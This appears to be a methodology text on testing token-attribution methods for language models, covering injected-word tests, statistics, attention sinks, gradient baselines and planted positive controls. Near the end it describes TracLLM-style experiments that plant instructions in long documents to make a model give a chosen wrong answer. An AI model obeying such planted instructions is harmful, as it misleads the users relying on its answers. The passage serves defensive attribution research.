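The statistic $\delta$ runs from −1 to 1, and a random scorer averages 0. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) expresses the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve plots the share of injected words that score below a cut-off against the share of original words that do, as the cut-off varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen original word scores higher than a randomly chosen injected word, with ties counting as half. So $\text{AUC} = (\delta + 1)/2$, and a random scorer averages 0.5.

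A perfect method can score below 1 on both statistics. Suppose a prompt has ten original words and two injected ones, and three of the original words have no influence on the reply. A perfect method gives those three words and the two injected words a score of zero. Of the 20 pairs of an original and an injected word, the original word scores higher in 14 and ties in 6, so $\delta$ is 0.7 and the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.85 could therefore come from a perfect method on prompts where some original words have no influence, or from a flawed method on prompts where they all do.

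Both measures are sensitive to pooling words across prompts. In the pair of prompts with 4 and 18 original words, a scorer that gives every word in a prompt the same share has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within each prompt. If the tester pools the words, the original word scores higher than the injected word in 8 of the 88 pairs, lower in 36 and the same in 44. The AUC falls to 0.34, so the scorer appears to favour injected words. Calculating the AUC for each prompt and averaging the results avoids this.

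### Testing several methods at once

A tester who compares many methods or models will find some significant differences by chance. In 16 independent tests with no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 56%. Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $0.05/m$, so only the first would be significant.

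The result of Holm's correction depends on which tests count as one family. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* applies it across fourteen models for one set of comparisons and across thirteen for another. A tester should choose the families before seeing the results and use enough shuffles. With 100 tests in a family, the smallest p-value must be 0.0005 or less for any result to be significant at the 0.05 level, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles.

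### "Lower than the original words" and "close to zero"

All comparisons with original words can show only that injected words score lower. A method could pass them while giving injected words a substantial share of the importance. To check whether irrelevant text gets almost no importance, a tester has to compare the injected words' scores with zero.

It isn't enough to find that these scores are "not significantly different from zero", because a small study will often find that whatever the truth is. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester states a margin in advance, such as a fifth of an average word's share, and claims that the scores are close to zero only if the data rule out a mean as large as the margin. Suppose the injected word's score, multiplied by $n$, has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts:

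| Number of prompts | Standard error | Significantly above zero? | Upper 95% limit for the mean | Below the margin of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | No | 0.23 | No |
| 100 | 0.030 | Yes | 0.11 | Yes |

With 10 prompts, a tester who looked only for a significant difference from zero would find none and declare success, although the true mean could be above the margin. With 100 prompts, the mean is almost certainly above zero but well below the margin, which is the more useful finding.

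If scores can be negative, the tester has to rule out large values in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests. Importance scores are often heavily skewed, with many zeros and a few large values, so a bootstrap over prompts may give more reliable limits than the standard formulas.

A score of zero must also mean "no influence" on the tester's scale. TokenSHAP's leave-one-out scores don't reliably meet this condition, with or without normalisation. The plain leave-one-out score, $1 - s_i$, meets it if the model's replies don't vary. For exact Shapley values, the margin must also allow for words like "Hilton", whose correct score is not zero.

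### Repeated sampling when replies vary

Because sampled replies differ by chance, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose comparing groups of replies instead of single ones. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), works as follows for each word in a prompt:

1. Ask GPT-4 for a few close substitutes, such as "accused" for "defendant".
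2. Sample 40 replies to the original prompt and 40 to the prompt with a substitute.
3. Turn each reply into an embedding.
4. Measure how far apart the two groups of embeddings are.
5. Shuffle the replies between the groups 500 times to see how large a distance chance would produce.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over the substitutes.

The measure in the fourth step is the energy distance. If $y_a$ are the $k$ replies to the original prompt, $y'_b$ are the $k$ replies to the altered one, and $d$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings, it is

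$$E = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b)$$

The first term is twice the average distance between replies from different groups, and the other two subtract the average distance within each group, so ordinary variation among the replies largely cancels out. If the model answers only "No" or "Yes", and the distance is 1 between different answers and 0 between identical ones, the formula reduces to $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of "No" in the two groups. When 30 of 40 replies are "No" in one group and 20 of 40 in the other, $E$ is 0.125, and the permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

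The distance is rarely zero, even if the change to the prompt has no effect. If both prompts produce "No" with a probability of 75%, $E$ averages about 0.019 with 40 replies per prompt. A tester therefore needs the shuffled values to judge whether a distance is large.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), a companion paper, explains why the test has to shuffle the replies rather than the distances between them. Two groups of 40 replies yield 1,600 distances between the groups, but each reply contributes to 40 of them, so the distances are correlated. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake of pooling words. The paper also found that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts, so a tester may need more replies for those prompts.

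The companion paper also illustrates the problem of multiple tests. It tested whether putting instructions such as "Act as a comedian" in front of a medical question changed the replies, using eight roles and nine models. It marked 18 of the 72 results as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the effects are probably real, but we can't tell from the table which ones.

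DBSA replaces words instead of deleting them, so it measures sensitivity to wording. Replacing "lantern" with "lamp" might not change the replies, even if the presence of either word makes the model write about lighting. To adapt DBSA for an injection test, the tester should delete the injected word and compare the replies with and without it.

The p-values need correcting too. The code printed with DBSA uses the formula that can return zero, although the companion paper uses the one that adds one to the numerator and denominator. Averaging p-values also makes the test too strict. If a word has three substitutes with no effect and their p-values are independent, the average falls below 0.05 about once in 1,800 cases instead of once in 20, so the procedure will miss many real effects.

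In one of the paper's examples, the five highest-scored words in a patient's record all had high p-values, which Rauba and colleagues take to confirm the model's stability. But a high p-value may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a change, and the companion paper warns that such a result doesn't show that the two sets of replies have the same distribution. An equivalence test with a stated margin would be the right way to support a claim of stability. It could also replace the unchanged-output filter when replies vary, by keeping a prompt only if the distance is reliably below the margin.

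Sampling more replies per prompt does not make up for testing too few prompts. Suppose the true gap between original and injected words has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and random decoding adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 when the tester samples one reply per altered prompt.

| Prompts | Replies per altered prompt | Relative cost | Standard error of the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
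| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0.044 |

Using 200 prompts with one reply each is almost as precise as using 50 prompts with 40 replies each, and it requires a tenth as many replies. Collecting many replies per prompt is worthwhile when the tester wants to draw a conclusion about an individual prompt, such as whether to keep it in the test.

### Random variables as a cut-off

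Statisticians were adding irrelevant inputs to data long before the injection test, usually to choose variables rather than to test a method. Suppose a table records 50 measurements for each of 1,000 patients and whether the patient recovered. An analyst adds a column of random numbers, known as a random probe, and ranks all 51 columns by how well they predict recovery. Any measurement that ranks below the probe is a candidate for removal.

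Boruta, which Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published in 2010, makes a more realistic probe for each variable by shuffling its values among the patients. The shuffled copy has the same values as the original but no connection with recovery. Boruta trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on the real and shuffled columns together and records a hit for every real variable that scores higher than the best shuffled one. It repeats this with new shuffles and keeps the variables that get a hit in significantly more than half of the rounds.

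Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, provide a stronger guarantee. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same relationships with all the other variables but no connection of its own with the outcome. In the most general version, swapping any variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged. The analyst calculates $W_j$, the importance of variable $j$ minus the importance of its knockoff. If the variable is irrelevant, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The analyst finds the smallest cut-off $t$ for which

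$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects the variables with $W_j \ge t$. On average, at most a share $q$ of the selected variables will be irrelevant. If 20 variables lie above the cut-off and one lies below its negative, the ratio is 2/20, or 10%.

These guarantees don't hold for injected words. The patients had already recovered or not when the analyst added the random column, so the column can't have affected the outcome. But a language model reads the injected word before it replies, so the word may change the reply. It may also change the scores of the original words, as "Hilton" did for "Paris" and "weather".

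Shuffling fails for a different reason. Boruta can shuffle a column of blood pressures because every patient has a value, but the fifth words of two prompts are not values of the same variable. Knockoffs would require an artificial word that fits the rest of the prompt exactly as well as the original does, and "lantern" in a sentence about health clearly doesn't. A language model could suggest more natural substitutes, but nobody could verify that they fit exactly as well.

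Injected words can still show how high a method's scores go by chance. Suppose a tester makes 19 copies of a prompt, each with a different injected word, and an original word outscores the injected word in every copy. If the original word's score were another draw from the same distribution as the 19 injected scores, it would be the highest of the 20 5% of the time. But the original word fits the sentence better than the injected words do, and its score may vary between copies, so the 5% is a rough guide rather than a guaranteed error rate.

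### What a report should include

A reader needs the following details to check the result of an injection test:

- The number of prompts, where they came from, how long they were, and how many the tester dropped and why.
- The injected words, how the tester chose them, and how many went into each prompt.
- The rule for choosing positions, including whether a word could go at the beginning or end.
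- The model and its decoding settings, the number of replies to each prompt, and the random seeds for the injections, the subsets and the replies. A seed is the starting number that lets someone else reproduce the same random choices.
- The formula for scaling the scores, and whether the conclusion changes without it.
- The unit of analysis, which should normally be the prompt, and how the tester combined several injections into the same prompt.
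- The effect size with a confidence interval, alongside the same figures for a random scorer on the same prompts.
- The exact test, the number of shuffles, the number of ties and the correction for multiple tests.
- The margin for any claim that scores are close to zero, and when the tester chose it.

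## What a pass or a failure shows about a method

Even a large, statistically sound gap between the scores of original and injected words can have more than one cause. The method may have detected that the model ignored the injected words, or scored them low for another reason, such as their position in the prompt. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may actually have used the injected words.

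### Four possible outcomes

Each injected word either influenced the model's output or didn't, and the method scored it either high or low.

| | Method scores the word high | Method scores the word low |
|---|---|---|
| The word influenced the output | Correct score, counted as a failure | Missed influence, counted as a pass |
| The word had no influence | False alarm, counted as a failure | Correct score, counted as a pass |

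Without a filter, a tester treats every injected word as if the model ignored it. If the tester injects one word into each of 100 prompts and the model responds to it in 30, a perfectly faithful method gives those 30 words high scores and passes only 70 times. A scorer that doesn't use the model at all, and gives a low score to any word that looks out of place, passes all 100 times but is wrong in 30. Any scorer that rates injected words low more than 70% of the time would beat the faithful method.

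The unchanged-output filter discards the 30 prompts on which the model's output changed. The faithful method and the out-of-place scorer both pass on all 70 remaining prompts, so the test no longer penalizes faithfulness, but it also can't distinguish the two methods. These prompts can reveal false alarms but not missed influence.

A pass is stronger evidence for a method when a flawed method would be less likely to pass. Over hundreds of prompts, a random scorer will almost never show a clear gap, so a pass is strong evidence that a method isn't scoring at random. But it is almost no evidence that a method tracks the model better than the out-of-place scorer does, because that scorer is likely to pass too.

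A tester can investigate failures by deleting each high-scoring injected word and comparing the model's replies with and without it. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the high score was probably right. The tester should run the same check on a random sample of the passes, because the method may have given low scores to words that did affect the reply.

### A rater that never runs the model

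Vitale and colleagues' experiment with pieces of other prompts included something close to an out-of-place scorer. They gave GPT-5-mini the prompt, the model's output and the list of pieces, and asked it to divide a total score of 1 among the pieces. GPT-5-mini served as a stand-in for a human annotator and never ran the explained model on a changed prompt.

The rater's scores therefore can't reflect how a particular model depends on its input. If Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and GPT-4.1-nano wrote the same function for the same prompt, GPT-5-mini would receive the same text in both cases. It would have no basis for scoring a piece differently for the two models, even if only one of them relied on it.

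The instructions also defined a high score as meaning that a piece is essential "for understanding what the code does", and a low score as meaning that it is less relevant or even misleading. This differs from influence, because a faithful method should give a high score to a misleading piece that caused the model to write the wrong code.

Lower Noise Scores are better in the table below. A negative Cliff's delta favours FeatureSHAP.

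| Task and model | FeatureSHAP, mean | Rater, mean | Rater, median | Cliff's delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.020 | −0.5 | < 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.010 | −0.4 | < 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.010 | −0.4 | < 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.1 | 0.868 |
| Code summarization | | | | | |
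| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.020 | −0.4 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.020 | −0.6 | < 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.020 | −0.6 | < 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.020 | −0.4 | < 0.05 |

The rater had the lower mean in three of the eight settings and FeatureSHAP in the other five. All six significant differences favoured FeatureSHAP, including one where the rater's mean was lower. Only 54 cases passed the filter for GPT-4.1-nano on code generation, so the high p-value there doesn't show that the two methods were equally good.

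Averaged over the eight settings, the mean Noise Score was 0.022 for FeatureSHAP, 0.024 for the rater and 0.082 for TokenSHAP. TokenSHAP's mean was 2.2 to 7.6 times the rater's in every setting, although Vitale and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference. Ranking methods by mean Noise Score would therefore put the rater, which never runs the model, ahead of TokenSHAP, which does.

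FeatureSHAP's advantage in the significance tests may come partly from the rater giving irrelevant pieces a small round score instead of zero. The rater's medians of 0.01 and 0.02 suggest that it often does this. FeatureSHAP's median was always 0.000, so the rater would lose many direct comparisons by a tiny margin.

Vitale and colleagues recognise that the rater can detect injected text from its "semantic incongruity" with the rest of the prompt, and present this as a reason to prefer FeatureSHAP, whose scores come from the model's responses. It is also a weakness of the Noise Score, which doesn't distinguish between the two ways of getting a low value. Vitale and colleagues say they gave the rater, GPT-5-mini, the prompt from the benchmark. If they mean the version without the injection, the rater could have picked out the injected piece even more easily, because it appeared in the list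 but not in the prompt.

To control for this, a tester can inject text that fits the prompt. In "Give three helpful tips for staying healthy", the injected word "helpful" fits and may well leave the reply unchanged. If it does, a method that measures the model's response should score the word low, but a rater looking for words that don't belong will have no reason to.

### Attention collects on uninformative tokens

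Attention scores can pass the injection test because of the first token in the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the attention heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. In many models, this token only marks the start of the text. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recounts a common hypothesis that, because attention weights must add up to one, a head learns to put its spare attention on a harmless token when no token is relevant.

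Suppose a prompt has ten original tokens and one injected token, which the tester never puts first. The first token gets 0.6 of the attention, and the other ten tokens get 0.04 each. The original tokens then average

$$\frac{0.6 + 9 \times 0.04}{10} = 0.096$$

against 0.04 for the injected token. The gap of 0.056 is larger than the 0.033 that Horovicz and Goldshmidt reported for TokenSHAP, although these attention scores contain no information about which token the tester injected.

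Punctuation can have a similar effect, because original prompts contain it and injected words don't. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that tokens at boundaries in the text receive 1.4 to 1.7 times more attention per occurrence than content tokens. The pattern depends on the model. In the translation model NLLB-200, attention collects on a language tag, wherever it stands, and on punctuation marks, in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. The simplest control is to leave start markers and punctuation out of both groups and rescale the remaining scores.

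*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a more careful way to use attention. The method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head by comparing the head's attention with the results of deleting tokens. The paper reports that AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for each prompt. Because AT2 learns from deletions, it may also learn the distortions they cause.

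### Gradients, position and rare words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gradient gives a good estimate of the effect of removing a whole word only if the model is roughly linear over that change, and that ordinary training does not encourage this linearity.

Suppose a model chooses between "No" and "Yes", and the logit in favour of "No" is 10x, where x is 1 when a decisive word is present and 0 when it is absent. Deleting the word lowers the probability of "No" from almost 100% to 50%. But the probability curve is nearly flat at the full prompt, with a gradient of only about 0.0005. A method that scores words by this gradient would give the decisive word about as low a score as an injected word with no influence, so it would fail the test because it underrates the original word. Using the gradient of the logit instead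 fixes this example, since that gradient is 10.

Gradient methods can also favour certain positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two small classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level. Over ten training runs, the researchers recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest, and measured how far the positions of these tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1.

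On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, while no other method scored above 0.37. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the first token. Integrated gradients was less biased by position but was biased towards full stops over commas. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual deletion checks, were close to zero for every method and did not reveal the plain gradient's bias.

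A classifier that has learned nothing useful can still respond more strongly to its first token than to the others, so part of this pattern may faithfully reflect the model. Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases to a combination of the method, the model and the random seed. Whatever the cause, the remedy for the injection test is to inject words at every position equally often, including the first and the last.

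A random dictionary word is also rarer than most of the words around it, so a method that overrates rare words would be more likely to fail. The evidence that gradients overrate rare words is weak. *Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022) found that high-scoring words often had a lower mean frequency in the training data. But median frequencies showed no obvious difference, the results varied between datasets and models, and the paper concludes that the relationship is "not certain". *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) found that integrated-gradients scores varied most for low-frequency words, possibly in part because rare words have fewer scores to average. A tester can avoid this possible bias by injecting words that are about as common as the original ones.

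### The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the real embeddings $x$ with baseline embeddings $x'$ that stand for missing text. Its score for one coordinate of an embedding is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A word's score is usually the sum over its coordinates.

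If the injected token is the same as the baseline token, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every coordinate, so the score is zero too. A method will therefore always pass a test that injects padding tokens and uses padding as the baseline, even if the padding changes the model's reply.

In less extreme cases, the baseline still affects the size of the score. Suppose a word's embedding is the single number 2, and the model's output is 0.1 times the embedding. With a baseline of 0, the word scores 0.2. With a baseline of 1.8, perhaps the average over the vocabulary, it scores 0.02. The first baseline makes the same word in the same model look ten times as important as the second does.

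*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. It warns that scores are reliable only with an appropriate baseline. Finding one is hard for a model that never saw missing text in training. Madsen and colleagues trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on partly masked text so that it would learn to treat the mask token as "no information here".

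The steps between the baseline and the real text are also a problem, because most of them don't correspond to real words. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares one of its own gradient scores with a version that adds up gradients over such steps, and concludes that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs". A tester should run the injection test with at least two baselines, none of them among the injected tokens, and check that the conclusion holds for each.

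### Deletion repairs the prompt

Grammar gives deletion methods an advantage in this test. Deleting "lantern" from "Give three lantern tips for staying healthy" restores a normal sentence. Deleting "for" leaves "Give three lantern tips staying healthy", which is less grammatical than before. If broken grammar changes the reply, "for" will score higher than "lantern", regardless of what either word contributes to the meaning.

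Deletion checks have the same weakness, which Madsen and colleagues also raise for deletion methods. In an injection test, the model's reaction to damaged text mostly raises the scores of the original words, which widens the gap between them and the injected words. The damage can also narrow the gap, as when removing "weather" left the words "Paris Hilton".

The tester can check how much of the score gap between original and injected words comes from grammar by comparing injected words only with original words that are grammatically optional. In "Give three simple tips for staying healthy", deleting "simple" leaves a complete sentence, just as deleting an injected word such as "lantern" does. If "simple" still scores higher than an injected word, damaged grammar is unlikely to be the reason.

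A broader control is to repeat the test on a model with random weights. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, describes this as a standard check on attribution methods, because scores that look the same for a trained and an untrained model can't reflect what the model learned. If injected words score lower on the untrained model too, the gap comes from the text or the procedure. But the check would miss the first-token problem if it develops during training.

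### Words, tokens and sentences

The choice of injected material changes what a method has to do to pass.

| Material | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary word | "lantern" | Usually breaks the sentence, so it is easy to spot |
| Random token | "less" | May join the word before it |
| Nonsensical sentence | Zebras navigating by sonar | Easy to spot from its topic alone |
| Fluent off-topic sentence | "Implement binary search" | The model may follow it |

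A random token can do more harm than a whole word because it can merge with the word before it. If the tester inserts "less" after "use" in "Explain how to use a compass", the prompt becomes "Explain how to useless a compass", which destroys an original word as well as adding a new one. Deleting the token restores the original word, so its high score may be correct. Tokens that begin with a space avoid this problem.

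No material is hardest for every method. A rare token is difficult for any method that overrates rare words, but a rater can recognise it at once. A fluent sentence is harder for the rater, but it is also more likely to influence the model, so fewer cases pass the filter. Vitale and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini only with pieces of other prompts, which should be harder for it than sentences about zebras. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's experiment, Llama 3 rated single words and barely did better than random scores. The two experiments differ in the rater, the material, the filter and the measure, so they don't show which of these caused the difference in results. A tester can separate these effects by running the same methods on at least two kinds of material.

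### Long passages of fluent text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, used much longer injections. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long essay on other subjects, and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured how much of the total score each method gave to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. They treated the essay as irrelevant.

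The table shows their results for LLaMA-2-7B. The ratios, calculated from the reported shares, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an essay token. GradNorm uses the length of the gradient, and input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding. ABO, the researchers' own method, learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely.

| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Ratio per token | Relevant share, 4,000 tokens | Ratio per token |
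|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.0 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| GradNorm | 11.5% | 1.6 | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| Input × gradient | 12.2% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 2.7 | 5.2% | 2.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 3.3 | 6.6% | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 8.8 | 18.8% | 12.1 |

With 1,000 tokens, TokenSHAP gave 82% of the total score to the irrelevant essay, although the average relevant token scored 2.7 times as high as the average essay token. TokenSHAP would therefore pass a test that only requires irrelevant tokens to score lower on average than relevant ones, but it would fail a test that requires the irrelevant text as a whole to score close to zero.

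Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe accuracy falling steeply as the text gets longer. For TokenSHAP and AT2, the extra text explains the drop between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The number of relevant tokens stayed at about 75 while the essay grew, and the ratio per token was slightly higher at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The two gradient methods, however, got worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from the rest. A tester who varies the amount of injected text should therefore report the average score per token as well as the total share.

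The essay is only assumed to be irrelevant. A correct answer shows that the essay didn't mislead the model, but the essay may still have changed the probability of that answer, as irrelevant text often does. A faithful method could then give each essay token a tiny score, which adds up over thousands of tokens. In an example for AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the", which fits the tendency of attention to collect on uninformative tokens.

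The layout may also have inflated some methods' scores. The researchers averaged results over hidden sentences placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text, but the instructions always came first and the question always came last. Both counted as relevant, so a method that just favoured the beginning and end of the text would have scored well. Counting only the hidden sentence as relevant would remove this advantage.

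### Position, number, length and word class

The effects of inserting a word at a random position average out over many prompts, but not within a single prompt. For example, "lantern" may be harmless at the end of a request but disruptive between "staying" and "healthy". To judge a single prompt, a tester has to insert the same word in several places and average the results.

Injecting several words at once makes the original prompt harder for the model to recognise, and one injected word may make up for the absence of another, as happened with "camping" and "tent". Injecting only one word per copy of the prompt avoids both problems, but each copy needs its own set of runs.

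The number of tokens in a word matters when a method scores tokens but the tester compares words. "Krusty" splits into two tokens, while "the" is only one. If the tester adds up the token scores, a method that scores every token equally makes "Krusty" look twice as important as "the". Averaging the scores removes this effect but understates a word whose influence comes from only one of its tokens. It is safer to inject words with the same number of tokens as the original words they are compared with. Vitale and colleagues allowed a margin of about three tokens, which is small for a 20-token requirement but would be far too wide for a single word.

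Exchanging words between prompts can balance word class, frequency and length all at once. The tester injects "lantern" into the request for health tips, and "healthy" into a prompt that already contains "lantern", such as "Describe a lantern for a camping trip". Each word is then original in one prompt and injected in the other. A method that gives a word the same score in every prompt, whether because the word is rare, long or a noun, will show no gap on average between injected and original words once the scores are on the same scale. A method that detects which words don't belong will still pass.

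## Planting words that should score high

A method that gives every injected word a score of zero and every original word a random score would pass the injection test perfectly. To check whether a method also detects the words that matter, a tester can add a positive control, which is text they know influenced the output. The term comes from laboratory work, where a chemist tries a new lead test on a sample that contains lead before trusting a negative result.

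A positive control needs its own check, because a word that looks decisive may not have influenced the model. Zhang and colleagues, who hid passwords in long essays, also collected 50 arithmetic problems that a small DeepSeek model had got wrong by misreading them. In one problem, 25% of "the remaining" dance students take jazz, but the model calculated 25% of all the students. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the words it had overlooked, it solved 45 of the 50 problems. They don't report whether boosting other words helps as much. Still, "remaining" probably had little influence on the original wrong answer, so a faithful method should have scored it low, even though readers would consider it crucial.

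### Early designs

Poerner and colleagues (2018) built hybrid documents by joining passages from documents on different topics. If a classifier labels a hybrid document "sport", the highest-scored word should come from a passage about sport. But the label is the only evidence that the sport passage mattered. It doesn't show which word was responsible, and the classifier may have relied on a word like "goal" in a passage about business.

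Bastings and colleagues (2022) instead planted shortcuts by adding artificial tokens that predicted the label to a classifier's training data. They confirmed that the trained classifier relied on these tokens, then checked whether attribution methods ranked them at the top. This gives the tester unusual control over what the model uses. But the tester has to train the model, and a method that finds an artificial shortcut may not find the subtler patterns that a language model learns from ordinary text.

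Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, added an instruction such as "Give a detailed answer" to prompts for existing models and measured how much it changed the length of the reply. Other instructions targeted the reply's readability or topic. Their method scores a word by replacing it with an underscore and averaging the absolute change in the targeted property. They compared the highest word score within the instruction with the effect of the whole instruction. The correlation was positive in every combination they tried, although they had few results for one of their two models.

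This design measures the effect of the planted text on each prompt instead of assuming it, but the correlation doesn't show that the planted words outscored the rest of the prompt. Part of the correlation may also be due to chance, because the word scores and the measured effect of the instruction both depend on the replies to the full prompt, which varied at random. If those replies happen to be unusually long, both measures can rise.

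The full instruction "Respond in the form of a long story" usually changed the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies more than any single word in it did. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on the whole instruction, which a method that masks one word at a time can't detect.

### When the reply depends on several words

In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) tested a method called ZIP on 20 short instructions, each with one key word that determines the correct reply. In "Say the word green", the key word is "green". A method succeeds on a prompt if it gives the key word the highest score. ZIP scores a word by how often the reply changes when it deletes the word or replaces it with synonyms and related words that GPT-4 suggests. They compared ZIP with LIME, which only deletes words.

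| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 55% |

ZIP made two errors on GPT-4o mini, choosing "Print" instead of "carrot" and "direction" instead of "up". The percentages count ties as successes, such as when ZIP ranked "Print", "digits" and "123" equally on one prompt for Llama 2.

A random scorer would find the key word in about 20% of these prompts. But the key word comes last in 13 of the 20 prompts, so a scorer that always picks the last word would find it 65% of the time, more often than LIME did on three of the four models. A tester could remove this advantage by varying the key word's position.

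To show that the key words mattered, Gohari Sadr and colleagues published GPT-4o mini's replies to altered versions of four prompts. Changing "Repeat the term mirror" to "Repeat the term glass" changed the reply to "Glass", while "Recite the term mirror" still produced "Mirror". But other words also mattered in these examples. Deleting "Repeat" produced "Reflection", and deleting "Print" from "Print the digits 123" produced "One".

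On GPT-4o mini, LIME chose "Repeat" and "Print" as the most important words in these two prompts, and the researchers counted both choices as errors. If the model needs both "Repeat" and "mirror" to produce the right reply, and the other two words have no effect, then "Repeat" and "mirror" tie with Shapley values of 0.5, and LIME's choice of "Repeat" may have been faithful.

ZIP scores "mirror" higher than "Repeat" because it mostly replaces words, and many replacements for "Repeat" leave the reply unchanged. Suppose ZIP alters each word in nine ways. If deletion is the only alteration of "Repeat" that changes the reply, that word scores 11 out of 100, while "mirror" scores 100 if every alteration changes the reply. The test defines a key word largely by the effect of replacing it, which gives a replacement method the same kind of advantage that deletion methods have in deletion-based checks.

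In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) added instructions to long documents, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They counted an instruction as successful if the wrong answer appeared in the reply, and as a baseline they measured how often that answer appeared without the instruction. They then tested whether attribution methods could find the passages that contained the instruction. AttnTrace, a later method, was tested in a similar way.

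Leave-one-out did badly when the document contained several copies of the instruction, because deleting one copy left the others in place. Scoring each passage on its own worked well for repeated instructions but poorly when two plants had an effect only together. In one such pair, the first plant gave Bob's favourite phrase and the second told the model to reply with it. A test with only one kind of plant would have hidden one of these weaknesses.

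The answer key is approximate because it counts a passage as planted if it contains any part of the instruction. When an instruction runs across two passages, a method loses credit for leaving out a fragment that may have had no effect. Instructions to give a wrong answer also stand out in an article or a story, so a rater that never runs the model could find many of them.

### Whether the planted text took effect

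Zhang and colleagues' hidden passwords provide better evidence of influence. The sentence about the zone of Hagazin used invented words that the model was unlikely to have seen in training, so a model that gives the right password has almost certainly used that sentence. But a right answer doesn't show how much credit the sentence should get relative to the question and the opening instructions, and the published results combine all three.

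In another version, three sentences in the essay gave three different passwords: "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model favoured the first one. When the researchers increased its attention to the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and "Vin" became the model's answer. They used this result to motivate their own method, ABO, and did not score other methods on it. It could still make a good test, because the sentences differ by only one word and a rater who sees only the prompt can't tell which password the model will choose. "Vin" already had a probability of about 14% before the change, so the second sentence may have had some influence then, and its correct score need not be zero.

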